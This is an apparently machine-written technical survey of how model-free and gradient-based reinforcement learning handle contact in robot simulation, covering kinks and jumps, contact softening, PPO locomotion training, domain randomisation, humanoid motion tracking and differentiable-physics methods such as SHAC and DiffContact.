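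These counts exaggerate the difficulty somewhat, because many combinations are physically impossible and a good solver can discard whole families of sequences without trying them. Kim and colleagues used such a solver to find provably optimal solutions to their 30-step point-mass tasks, where three modes per step allow about $2 \times 10^{14}$ sequences. But Pang and colleagues report that these solvers scale poorly to complex systems, so the number of sequences is still a serious problem for planners that choose modes explicitly. A model-free policy only outputs forces or joint targets, and the physics determines the modes.

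### A kink and a jump

A *kink* is a sharp bend in a continuous function. Suppose a one-kilogram block rests on a table and friction can resist a push of up to 5 newtons, whether or not the block is already moving. For a forward push of $F$ newtons, the acceleration is zero up to 5 newtons and $F - 5$ metres per second squared above that, with a kink at 5 newtons. At a push of 4 newtons the derivative is zero, so a gradient-based optimiser set up to make the block move would not increase the push.

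Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 newtons to the push makes the total exceed 5 newtons in about 31% of trials. The derivative is 1 in those trials and 0 in the rest, so the derivative of the average acceleration is about 0.31. Because this derivative is positive, the optimiser now increases the push.

Both gradient estimators from the previous section converge to this value. Without further refinements, reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 224 first-order samples or 770 zeroth-order samples. Differentiable physics can therefore still save samples at a kink, provided there is some noise.

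A *jump* is a break in the function itself. Suppose somebody throws a ball from ground level at 10 metres per second towards a thin wall 2 metres high and 5 metres away. If the ball leaves at an angle just above 38.8 degrees, it clears the wall and lands about 10 metres from the thrower. If it leaves just below that angle, it hits the wall and drops to the base of the wall, 5 metres from the thrower.

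Just above the critical angle, the derivative of distance with respect to angle is about 8 centimetres per degree. Just below it, the derivative is zero because every ball that hits the wall ends up in the same place. Neither derivative includes the 5 metres gained by clearing the wall.

If the thrower aims one degree too low, with a standard deviation of two degrees, the average distance increases by about 89 centimetres per degree, but averaging the derivatives of individual throws gives only about 2. The zeroth-order estimate avoids this error, as it did in the landing example. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) had already warned about averaging derivatives where the dynamics jump.

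In a similar throwing experiment by Suh and colleagues, optimisation with first-order gradients got stuck where the distance was flat, while optimisation with zeroth-order gradients found the best throw. Rounding the top of the wall with a dome would make the distance continuous, but it would still change steeply enough to cause empirical bias, like the centimetre-wide ramp in the landing example.

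Contact introduces both kinks and jumps into a robot's equations of motion. In continuous time, the friction force reverses abruptly when an object reverses its sliding direction. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation* (Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues, 2024) explains that a simulator that advances in time steps removes this jump. If full friction would more than stop the object during a step, the simulator applies just enough force to bring it to rest, which leaves a kink in the velocity. Impacts and sharp corners are harder to handle because a small change in position can determine whether two objects collide, or which face of a box a finger touches.

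### Stiff springs, time steps and chaos

The *penalty method* avoids jumps by replacing rigid contact with a spring. Surfaces can overlap by a small depth $d$, and a force of roughly $f_n = kd$ pushes them apart. The derivative of the force with respect to depth is the spring constant $k$, so a stiff spring produces large derivatives, which multiply over the steps of a rollout.

Suh and colleagues tested two spring constants in a simulated pushing task. The optimiser had to find 200 successive forces to apply to one block so that it pushed a second block to a goal. First-order gradients performed better with $k = 10$, and zeroth-order gradients performed better with $k = 1000$. If $k$ is in newtons per metre, first-order gradients did better only with a very unrealistic spring, because a one-kilogram block resting on the soft spring would sink by 98 centimetres, compared with about 1 centimetre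 on the stiff one.

Softening friction involves a similar compromise. Many simulators let the friction force change gradually from one direction to the other across a narrow range of sliding speeds, called the *slip tolerance*. Suppose the tolerance is 1 millimetre per second and noise spreads the sliding speed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres per second. Only about one sample in 250 then falls in the range where friction has a slope, which again produces empirical bias. A wider tolerance makes the gradient easier to estimate, but it also makes objects that should stay still creep under a steady load.

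In another of Suh and colleagues' tasks, an object slid across a box with this softened friction. Zeroth-order gradients succeeded. First-order gradients improved the result faster at first, but performance then collapsed because they did not capture the drop at the edge of the box.

Simulating motion in time steps causes a stranger error. Suppose a ball rolls towards a wall at one metre per second and bounces back at the same speed. The simulator checks for a collision every 10 milliseconds, during which the ball travels 1 centimetre, and reverses the ball's direction at the first check after it reaches the wall.

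Starting the real ball 1 millimetre closer to the wall makes it bounce earlier and finish 1 millimetre farther away. In the simulator, a change this small usually leaves the bounce at the same check, so the ball finishes 1 millimetre closer. The simulator's derivative therefore has the right size but the wrong sign. When the starting point moves far enough to bring the bounce forward by one check, the final position jumps 2 centimetres away from the wall. Over larger changes in starting position, these jumps restore the correct trend.

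Shorter time steps make the simulated path more accurate, but the derivative in this example stays wrong no matter how short the steps are. Schwarke and colleagues found similar errors even when objects don't bounce. Beker and colleagues cite a proof by Stewart and Anitescu that such errors can persist under Coulomb friction as the time step shrinks.

One remedy is to calculate the *time of impact*, the moment within the step when the surfaces meet, and reverse the ball's motion at that moment. This gives the correct derivative in the rolling example. Schwarke and colleagues note that the usual calculation assumes the gap closes at constant speed, which is often untrue, and that researchers disagree about how much calculating the time of impact helps optimisation.

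Suh and colleagues used a time-of-impact calculation in a simulated tennis task, where a paddle had to bounce balls towards a target. The policy had 21 parameters and each rollout lasted 200 steps. The policy from zeroth-order training returned balls from a range of starting positions, but the one from first-order training missed many of them. Calculating the exact time of a hit doesn't remove every jump, because the derivative still doesn't account for a ball that just misses the paddle.

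Even motion without contact can produce useless derivatives. Suh and colleagues simulated a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end. Its motion is *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in the starting position grow rapidly. If each step multiplies a difference by 1.05, 200 steps multiply it by about 17,000. The exact derivative of a single rollout may therefore be enormous even though the average outcome changes only gently with the starting position. As the simulated rollouts got longer, the variance of the first-order gradient eventually exceeded that of the zeroth-order gradient.

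These experiments are small, and they test springs and time-of-impact calculations more than the solvers in many modern simulators. Suh and colleagues expect solvers that compute all the contact forces for a time step together to be less affected by stiffness, but no less affected by jumps caused by geometry.

### How simulators soften contact

The exact contact laws are also hard to solve, even when no derivatives are needed. Together they form a non-convex problem, and Beker and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Most simulators therefore relax at least one of the laws.

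MuJoCo, along with Drake, another robotics simulator, turns the problem into a convex one by dropping a term that allows surfaces to slide without separating. As a result, a sliding object hovers slightly. In the basic version of this relaxation, the gap is

$$\Delta t\,\mu\,\|v_t\|$$

For a box sliding at one metre per second with $\mu = 0.5$ and a time step of 2 milliseconds, the gap is 1 millimetre. A shorter time step makes the gap smaller. Le Lidec and colleagues (2023) say researchers still debate whether the gap matters for robotics.

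MuJoCo and Drake also add *regularisation*, which makes each contact slightly soft and guarantees a single solution. This makes the simulation fast and robust, but surfaces sink into each other in proportion to the force between them, and static friction disappears. In Beker and colleagues' example, a pen held between two fingers slowly slips down no matter how hard the fingers press. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, MuJoCo sets the softness for numerical convenience rather than from the properties of the material, whereas Drake sets it in a more physical way.

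| Method | Examples | Loss of realism |
|---|---|---|
| Convex soft contact | MuJoCo, Drake | Sliding objects hover; loaded contacts sink and creep |
| Friction pyramid instead of a cone | ODE, PhysX | Friction depends on the direction of sliding |
| Relaxed maximum dissipation | RaiSim | Friction may not directly oppose sliding |
| Penalty springs | dFlex | Surfaces overlap, or the springs become stiff |

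PPO can train a policy in any of these simulators, but the simulator's errors, such as a gripped object slowly slipping, carry over to the policy. Beker and colleagues regard regularised contact as the default for reinforcement learning because it is fast, but recommend the exact contact laws for grasping and in-hand manipulation.

*Central-path relaxation* softens contact specifically to obtain useful derivatives. It replaces the rule that force times separation speed is zero with a rule that the product equals a small positive number $\rho$. Consider a one-kilogram object touching the ground, and let $b$ be the upward velocity it would have after the step without any contact force. If the ground supplies an impulse $\lambda$ (force multiplied by time), the final velocity is $b + \lambda$. The hard and relaxed laws give

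$$\lambda = \max(0, -b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda(b + \lambda) = \rho \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 4\rho}}{2}$$

The hard law has a kink at $b = 0$, while the relaxed law is smooth. Suppose the object is already leaving the ground at 10 centimetres per second and $\rho = 0.01$. The hard law gives no impulse and a derivative of zero. The relaxed law gives a derivative of about $-0.28$, which an optimiser can use to predict how the contact would respond. But it also gives the object an unphysical push that adds about 6 centimetres per second to its velocity. Making $\rho$ smaller reduces this push but gradually brings the kink back.

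Kim and colleagues use the relaxed law only for derivatives and compute the motion with the hard simulator, which avoids the false push. The motion is as realistic as that simulator allows, but the derivatives no longer match it exactly.

### Why a noisy policy smooths contact

The relaxed formula is an example of *analytic smoothing*, which changes the equations. *Randomised smoothing* keeps the original equations and averages their results over noise:

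$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[f(x + w)\right]$$

Pang and colleagues prove that, for simple systems, averaging the contact law over noise is equivalent to relaxing it. In the ground-contact example, averaging the hard law $\max(0, -b)$ over random changes $w$ in $b$ gives exactly the relaxed formula if $w$ has density $2\rho/(w^2 + 4\rho)^{3/2}$. For complicated robots, they found similar behaviour in experiments but did not prove an exact match.

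A model-free policy already contains this kind of noise. Its actions vary randomly, so its expected return is an average over nearby actions. Le Lidec and colleagues (2022) show that the REINFORCE gradient with a baseline has the same form as the zeroth-order estimate used in randomised smoothing. When a robot tries slightly different pushes, some make the block slide and others don't, so the average return changes gradually between the two modes. This averaging is a large part of why model-free learning can cope with contact.

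The amount of noise matters. The table shows its effect on the block when the intended push is 4 newtons.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Derivative of average acceleration | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 N | 0.02 | 0.004 m/s² |
| 1 N | 0.16 | 0.08 m/s² |
| 2 N | 0.31 | 0.40 m/s² |

More noise gives a clearer direction for improvement, but it also moves the average further from the result of a steady push, which at 4 newtons leaves the block still. Engineers can start with plenty of noise and reduce it as training proceeds, which Le Lidec and colleagues' planner does automatically.

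Action noise has an advantage over softened equations because averaging over it adds no false forces. Every noisy rollout still obeys the simulator's contact laws, or the real ones if the robot is real. Adding noise directly to the state, as Pang and colleagues do in some of their methods, can place a finger inside the object it should hold, and the simulator then has to push the two apart.

Noise also changes which solution looks best. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, a ball hits a pivoting bar, and the goal is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Hitting the bar closer to its tip transfers more, but a ball aimed slightly too far misses. First-order gradients moved the aim past the tip and couldn't bring it back. With zeroth-order gradients, the aim settled safely inside the tip because some of the noisy shots had missed.

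## How do model-free methods learn contact-rich skills, and at what cost?

Model-free methods learn most contact-rich skills in a simulator, where thousands of copies of a robot can practice at once and fall without damage. Engineers then load the trained policy onto a real robot. Robots trained this way climb stairs, turn cartwheels and twist the faces of a Rubik's cube with one hand. Less often, researchers train real robot arms directly, with a person demonstrating the task and correcting mistakes. Training in simulation requires a good simulator and a carefully designed reward, while training on real arms takes hours of robot time and human attention.

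Early efforts needed a lot of computation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI used PPO to train a humanlike hand with 20 motorised joints, on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Training ran for several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to cross stairs, slopes and scattered obstacles in under 20 minutes on one GPU. Earlier policies for rough ground had taken between 12 and 120 hours. Rudin and colleagues ran the physics, the policy and the learning on that GPU, which avoided slow data transfers and let them simulate thousands of robots in parallel.

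### How PPO trains a walking robot

Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot used for industrial inspection. The policy receives the robot's velocity, tilt and joint angles, along with 108 measurements of the ground nearby. It outputs a target angle for each joint fifty times a second, and a simple controller turns these targets into torques. Before each update, every copy follows the current policy for 24 steps, about half a second, so one update uses 98,304 steps. The training run of 1,500 updates uses about 147 million steps, or 34 days of robot time.

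PPO first estimates the advantage of each action. It starts from the error in the value function's prediction over a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive $\delta_t$ means that the step went better than predicted. One such error is a poor guide, because $V$ is itself an estimate and a bad step may only cause a stumble later. *Generalised advantage estimation* therefore adds the errors that follow, with shrinking weights:

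$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the first error, which has low variance but is biased by any mistakes in $V$, while $\lambda = 1$ uses all the later rewards, which is less biased but noisier. Rudin and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so the weight on later errors halves about every 11 steps, or 0.23 seconds, and a stumble counts mainly against the actions just before it. The sum also needs consecutive steps, and learning suffered when each robot supplied fewer than about 25.

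The policy then changes to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where the clip function holds $\rho_t$ between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action turned out well, making it up to 20% more likely raises the objective, but going further gains nothing. If it turned out badly, the gain stops once the action is 20% less likely. The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability the wrong way, because it leaves the objective free to pull that probability back. These limits let Rudin and colleagues take 20 gradient steps on each batch before collecting a new one. Clipping doesn't strictly prevent a large change, so they also lowered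 the learning rate whenever the new policy drifted too far from the old one.

The reward has nine terms. The main one pays for matching a commanded velocity $v^*$:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|v^* - v\|^2}{0.25}\right)$$

A robot told to walk at half a metre per second gets 37% of the maximum speed-matching reward if it stands still, 78% if it moves at half the target speed and 100% if it matches the target. Even a clumsy shuffle therefore scores higher than standing still. Other reward terms penalise collisions, large torques and jerky commands, and one encourages longer steps. Some policies still dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high or low until Rudin and colleagues adjusted the weights. To learn to walk, the two-legged robot Cassie needed an extra reward for standing on one foot.

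A *curriculum* makes the task harder as the robot improves. The easiest stairs have steps 5 centimetres high, and the hardest have steps of 20. A robot that walks off the edge of its square of terrain starts its next attempt on a harder square, while one that covers less than half the commanded distance moves to an easier square. As with the landing drone, the policy can learn only if random actions sometimes succeed. A robot that has never climbed anything may get over a 5-centimetre step by accident, but probably not a 20-centimetre one.

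The trained policy ran on a real ANYmal without further training, and the robot climbed and descended stairs even though its simulator, PhysX, made friction depend on the direction of sliding. The main problem was the robot's map of the ground, which was much less accurate than the simulated one, so Rudin and colleagues limited the robot to 0.6 metres per second. ANYmal's springy motors are hard to model by hand, so they simulated them with a neural network that predicts torque from joint commands. This made part of the simulator a learned model, although PPO itself remained model-free.

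### Training for physics that nobody has measured

No simulator has exactly the right friction or masses. *Domain randomisation* deals with this by giving each simulated robot slightly different physics. If $\xi$ stands for the randomised quantities, the policy maximises its average return over all of them:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta(\tau \mid \xi)}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

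The policy's parameters don't affect $\xi$, so the policy gradient has the same form as before. Rudin and colleagues randomly chose a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings, and pushed the robots every ten seconds.

OpenAI tested how much the choice of ranges matters. The robot hand had to turn a block to a series of target orientations, up to 50 in a row. With ranges that engineers had chosen by hand, the policy averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. OpenAI then started with a single simulated environment and had a program widen the ranges whenever the policy performed well enough. After the same training time, this policy averaged slightly fewer successes in simulation, 40.5, but 13.3 on the real hand. A longer and larger training run raised the real-hand average to 32.

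The hand's policy also had a memory, which let it adapt while it worked. In simulation, the hand's first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later turns, which took about 4 seconds each. When OpenAI erased the memory partway through, the hand slowed down again and then recovered. A policy with no explicit model can therefore learn to infer something about the dynamics from recent experience, even though it was never trained to predict the next state.

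Policies that OpenAI trained from the start on wider fixed ranges of randomisation took longer to learn, and OpenAI suspected that they would never learn a hard enough task. Researchers disagree about how much randomisation is useful. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) randomised only friction, joint offsets and the torso's centre of mass, besides pushing the robot. They credit careful modelling for their results and warn that too much randomisation degrades the motion. By contrast, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) also randomised body masses and motor gains, and found that this made similar motions more stable on the real robot.

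### Humanoids that copy people

BeyondMimic is a *motion tracker*. Engineers convert a recording of a person to the proportions of a robot, and the policy earns reward for staying close to it. The recording replaces most of the reward design because it already specifies how a movement, such as a cartwheel, should look. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) extended the method from one policy per recording to a single policy for 611 hours of recordings. Both projects used PPO on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints.

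Other groups have replaced PPO with model-free methods that reuse old data. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) sped up TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and normally uses the lower estimate. The later 15-minute method includes FastSAC, a faster version of soft actor-critic. As in DDPG, the gradient passes through the critic and not the physics.

| Project | Task | Training | Result on hardware |
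|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, BeyondMimic | G1 copies recordings of about three minutes | 1,500 to 10,000 PPO updates per motion in five tests | Cartwheels and 360° jumps among 29 difficult clips; occasional failures, no overall rate |
| Luo, Yuan and colleagues, SONIC | G1 copies many kinds of motion with one policy | 128 GPUs for 7 days, about 21,000 GPU-hours | 123 of 124 motions succeeded |
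| Seo and colleagues, FastTD3 | Booster T1 walks using 12 joints | Under 3 hours on one GPU for a range of simulated benchmark tasks | Walked; no rate |
| Seo and colleagues, FastSAC | G1 and T1 walk using all joints | 15 minutes on one GPU | Both deployed; with separate training, G1 danced for over 2 minutes; no rate |

SONIC is the best-measured success and used the most computing. Its settings imply about 630 billion simulated steps, or 400 years of robot time. Much of this went toward covering a wider range of motions and gaining the last few percent of reliability. In one comparison on unfamiliar motions, a network with 42 million parameters succeeded on 99.6%, and one with 1.2 million still succeeded on 98.0%. Other methods can also train a humanoid with less computing. *SuperMimic* (2026) reports exceeding SONIC's tracking score after three hours on one GPU with a learned world model,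 and *∇PO* (2026) reports using first-order gradients to cut a five-hour PPO run on a smaller set of motions to 1.5 minutes.

Designing rewards also still takes work. SONIC's reward has 12 terms. When Seo and colleagues trained FastTD3 with a walking reward that others had tuned for PPO, the G1 made abrupt arm movements that would have been unsuitable on hardware. Stronger penalties fixed the gait, but PPO learned to walk too slowly with them. The FastSAC work used fewer than ten reward terms for walking, instead of the usual 20 or more. Its training runs are short enough to make it practical to revise a reward after seeing the gait it produces.

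Only parts of these humanoid systems are model-free. SONIC's tracker is model-free, but a separate generative model can supply the poses it follows, and a vision-language-action model trained on human demonstrations can supply its commands for handling objects. BeyondMimic trains its trackers without a model, then plans with a learned model, a diffusion network fitted to the trackers' behaviour. This network predicts future states and actions together, and a cost function steers the predictions towards a waypoint or away from an obstacle.

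Contact also explains some of the gap between simulator and robot. In SONIC's hardware tests, upper-body errors averaged 22.2 millimetres, almost the same as in simulation. Foot errors rose from 29.0 millimetres in simulation to 53.7 on the robot, which Luo, Yuan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of placing feet precisely under real contact. The robot still completed nearly every motion, so the simulator's contact errors made it less precise but usually didn't make it fall.

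### Learning on the robot itself

Training on a real robot avoids errors in simulated physics, but one robot cannot run 4,096 trials at once. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) noted in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that extensive trial and error can damage legged robots. They used a sample-efficient form of soft actor-critic to teach Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk with a modest number of real trials. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reduced the training time for walking on a real four-legged robot to 20 minutes.

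Exploration is harder for robot arms. An arm that moves at random will almost never fit a timing belt over its pulleys, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) solve this with human help in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The arm then practises by itself while a person watches, ready to take over with a hand controller when the arm goes wrong.

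Each training batch takes half its data from the demonstrations and half from the arm's recent practice. The learning algorithm is closely related to soft actor-critic. The reward is 1 when an image classifier labels the task complete and 0 otherwise, which avoids writing a dozen reward terms by hand. The critic learns what success looks like from the demonstrations and how to recover from mistakes the demonstrator never made from the corrections.

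After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task with HIL-SERL, the arms succeeded almost every time. They assembled a car dashboard, fitted parts to a computer motherboard, flipped an object in a pan and knocked a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Policies trained by cloning, on the same amount of human data, succeeded about half as often on average, and HIL-SERL's policies finished the tasks 1.8 times faster. The Y Combinator talk compared world models only with cloning, the weaker of these two model-free approaches.

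HIL-SERL's learning algorithm is model-free, but engineers built prior knowledge into the rest of the system. A pretrained vision network processes the camera images. For contact tasks, a hand-designed controller makes the arm yield like a spring when it meets resistance and limits how far the policy can push it, which protects the hardware while the policy explores.

A person still has to be present for every new task. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tries to get more out of each human correction by changing how the critic rates actions close to the human's. It starts from 20 demonstrations per task and covers five real tasks, including assembly and handling deformable objects. Training a thousand separate tasks with HIL-SERL would take 1,000 to 2,500 hours of supervised robot time, unless learning one task made the next one faster.

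One way to share learning between tasks is to start with a vision-language-action model that has already copied many demonstrations. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, takes this approach. The company trains a value function alongside the policy and uses it to label each action "good" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The policy learns from both, with the label as an extra input. At run time, setting the label to "good" steers the policy towards better actions. The training data include demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. The method needs no model of the dynamics and, unlike PPO, does not have to compare an action's probability under the old and new policies.

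Other projects apply reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models more directly. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes ConRFT, which combines behaviour cloning with a learned critic, and HAPO, which uses human interventions to steer the model away from poor movements. The paper criticises this line of work for using reinforcement learning for the whole task, including the easy approach before contact, and for not explicitly handling changes in what the cameras see.

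### Which tasks remain hard, and why

Non-differentiable contact does not prevent model-free learning, since model-free methods have learned walking, cartwheels and assembly. Some contact-rich tasks remain difficult, and a few experiments help to separate contact from other causes of this difficulty.

The Rubik's cube is a good test because the hand touches it in many places and its faces can jam. OpenAI gave the hand a fixed list of moves, so the policy did not have to work out the solution. The best policy completed half of a difficult scramble in six of ten attempts and all of it in two. In these attempts, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras estimated the angles instead, the same policy completed half the scramble in two attempts and all of it in none. Contact had not changed, so the additional failures came from perception. Even with the sensors, the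 policy failed to finish the scramble in eight of ten attempts, and nobody had accurately measured the cube's dynamics for the simulator.

SONIC makes a similar comparison on a humanoid, which had to pick up a drinks can, carry it to a bin, open the lid by stepping on a pedal, and throw the can in. A vision-language-action model trained on 1,000 demonstrations sent commands to the model-free tracker. The robot succeeded in 60% of trials when the commands were in the tracker's own compact code, but its movements became jerky and it never succeeded when they were explicit body poses. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only ten trials per task, but a drop from 60% to zero on the same task suggests that the command format was responsible.

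Contact is a more plausible cause of other failures. SONIC's tracker could not sit cross-legged or perform a "zombie crawl" in simulation, and Luo, Yuan and colleagues conclude that sustained or complex ground contact remains challenging. But the sitting pose was also far from anything in the training data, and the crawl exceeded the robot's range of movement. BeyondMimic sometimes failed while getting up from the floor because its estimate of the robot's position drifted. The estimator assumed that particular parts of the body were touching the ground, which is not true when a robot is lying down.

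A lack of data is the more likely obstacle to general-purpose manipulation. A walking robot has the same feet and much the same ground at every step, and engineers can generate as many simulated stairs as they need. Household objects differ in shape, weight, stiffness and friction, and a simulator needs a reasonably accurate model of each one before a robot can practise on it. Practising on real objects avoids the modelling, but each attempt takes time, and a person or another robot may have to put everything back afterwards. A world model learned from video might reduce the need for both the modelling and the real practice.

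## Do gradients through a physics simulator work better?

Where a suitable simulator exists, gradients through it now usually work better. In experiments from late 2026, first-order gradients trained robots to walk and to copy human motion at least as well as PPO did, with far fewer simulated steps and in much less time. Earlier gradient-based methods often did worse than PPO, and making them reliable took several years of fixes. PPO still does better on a few benchmarks, and researchers disagree about why the earlier methods failed.

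### Working backwards through a rollout

A first-order method simulates a rollout forwards, stores it, and then works backwards from the last step. This is *backpropagation through time*. Let $g_t$ be the derivative of the return with respect to the action at step $t$, and $u_t$ the derivative with respect to the state:

$$g_t = \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial a_t} + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\right)^{\top} u_{t+1}, \qquad u_t = \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial s_t} + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\top} u_{t+1} + \left(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\top} g_t$$

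An action affects the immediate reward and the next state. A state affects both of these and also the action that the policy chooses.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the drone hovers a metre short of the platform. Its plan has two pushes, both currently zero, and it loses points equal to the square of its final position plus the square of its final velocity. It ends at $p = -1$ and $v = 0$, so $u_2 = (2, 0)$: a position further forward would raise the score, while the velocity is already right. The last push changes only the final velocity, so its derivative is 0. One step earlier, $u_1 = (2, 2)$, because velocity at that point still affects the final position. The first push therefore has a derivative of 2, so the optimiser increases that push.

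The backward pass carries one vector the same length as the state, no matter how many parameters the policy has, so it suits large networks. It needs memory to store the details of every step. The simulator behind *∇PO* stores about 24 kilobytes per robot per control step, or 6 gigabytes for 4,096 robots over 64 steps. The derivatives of the dynamics still multiply from step to step, so the gradient can explode.

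### Shorter windows and mixed estimates

SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic, 2022) limits this multiplication by cutting each rollout into short windows. A critic estimates the reward after the window ends, and the policy maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N V(s_N)$$

If each step multiplies a small difference by 1.05, a window of 32 steps multiplies it by about 5, and a window of 200 steps by about 17,000. But the gradient from a very short window depends heavily on the critic's slope, which may be wrong. When *∇PO* varied the window on a simulated humanoid, all three runs with 16 steps diverged because the critic's values grew out of control. Windows of 64 steps worked best, scoring 0.869 after an hour and a half. Windows of 128 steps were stable but slow, and scored 0.839 in the same time.

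AHAC (adaptive horizon actor-critic, 2024) ends the window when contact becomes too stiff and uses the critic to estimate the return after that point. *Bundled Contact Gradients* points out that the gradient then contains no direct information about how an action affects the motion after a hard contact, which a walking robot often needs to learn.

Another repair is to mix the two kinds of gradient:

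$$\hat g = \alpha\, \hat g_1 + (1 - \alpha)\, \hat g_0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_0)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_0) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g_1)}$$

Here $\hat g_1$ is the first-order estimate and $\hat g_0$ the zeroth-order one, and the less noisy estimate gets more weight. In the landing example with the smooth reward $-x^2$, single samples have a variance of 4 for the first-order estimate and 30 for the zeroth-order one, so the first-order estimate gets a weight of 0.88. But with the jump at the platform's edge, the first-order samples have zero variance, so the first-order estimate gets all the weight even though it is always wrong.

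Suh and colleagues' *alpha-order* estimator guards against this by checking how far apart the two estimates are. Let $B$ be the distance between them, $\epsilon$ the uncertainty of the zeroth-order estimate, and $\gamma$ the error that the engineer will accept (here not the discount factor). If $\alpha B$ exceeds $\gamma - \epsilon$, the method lowers the weight to

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma - \epsilon}{B}$$

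For the jump, $B$ is about 0.242. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the weight drops from 1 to 0.21. But reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.05 takes about 500 landings, and with few samples the method uses only the zeroth-order gradient. The right $\gamma$ also varies widely across tasks. Onoda and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 100 million when they reran the method.

In *Where-to-Learn*, Chang, Yao and colleagues (2026) combine PPO and SHAC without averaging their gradients. They copy the current PPO policy, improve the copy with SHAC, and collect rollouts with both. They then use PPO to update the original policy from all the data, and discard the copy. Because the critic learns only from the original policy, any improvement by the copy shows up as a large positive advantage. A bad simulator gradient wastes some rollouts but never directly changes the original policy. Chang and colleagues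 report that this method needs fewer samples than PPO alone, and they ran a walking policy trained this way on a real two-legged robot.

### Softer contact, and where to put it

Shortening the window doesn't fix the derivative of a contact inside it, so Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2024) took the derivatives from a different model. They simulated a four-legged robot in Isaac Gym, which doesn't provide derivatives, and backpropagated through a simplified model that treats the whole robot as one rigid body. According to Kim and colleagues, the method transferred to hardware after training with only 64 simulated robots, but it relies on a fixed schedule for each foot and so can only refine a gait, not discover one.

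Schwarke and colleagues (2025) changed the contact itself, in the simulated motion as well as in the derivatives. They multiplied the contact force by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa d}}$$

where $d$ is the depth of overlap, negative when the surfaces are apart. A foot now feels the ground slightly before it lands, which gives the optimiser a slope to follow. If $d$ is in metres and $\kappa = 50$, a foot one centimetre above the ground already gets 38% of the contact force. With $\kappa = 300$ it gets 5%.

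Their four-legged robot also walked on hardware, but humanoids have less margin for error. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (September 2026) trained the Unitree G1 to run, jump, fight and dance with different values of $\kappa$, then moved the policies to MuJoCo. The robot fell in all 20 runs with $\kappa = 50$, in 16 with $\kappa = 100$ and in none with $\kappa = 300$.

Stiffer contact makes the gradients noisy again, which the paper addresses by averaging over nearby contacts. When a contact force exceeds 400 newtons, which is more than the robot weighs, the simulator makes ten copies of the robot. It shifts the foot in each copy by about a centimetre, runs all ten with the same actions for two control steps, and continues from their average. The backward pass averages the derivatives too. This makes the simulation somewhat less realistic, because the average of ten physically possible poses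 may not itself be physically possible.

With this change, SHAC matched PPO's reward with less than a tenth of the samples, while plain SHAC stalled at a low reward. In MuJoCo, the robot's body parts were out of position by an average of 34 centimetres for running, compared with 43 for PPO, and 14 for fighting, compared with 34 for PPO. The errors for jumping and dancing were nearly equal, but the robot trained with PPO never left the ground when it was supposed to jump. The motions also worked on a real G1, although the paper gives no success rate.

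### DiffContact: hard contact forwards, soft contact backwards

DiffContact, which Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, softens only the derivatives. Their point-mass tasks, mentioned earlier, and a 45-kilogram four-legged robot both needed softened friction as well as softened contact.

The policy sets targets for the robot's 12 joints 40 times a second. In the backward pass, the program starts from the simulated contact forces and uses a few Newton iterations to find nearby forces that satisfy the relaxed contact law. It then differentiates the law at those forces. The search converged within eight iterations for 99.95% of contacts. Very rarely, it finds an unphysical solution, such as ground that pulls on a foot, and the program sets the derivatives for that step to zero.

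Training uses one simulated robot and no critic. The robot moves for 20 control steps, or half a second, then the policy updates and the robot continues from where it was. The full run of 5,000 updates covers 100,000 steps, equivalent to 42 minutes of walking, and takes 108 seconds on a desktop processor.

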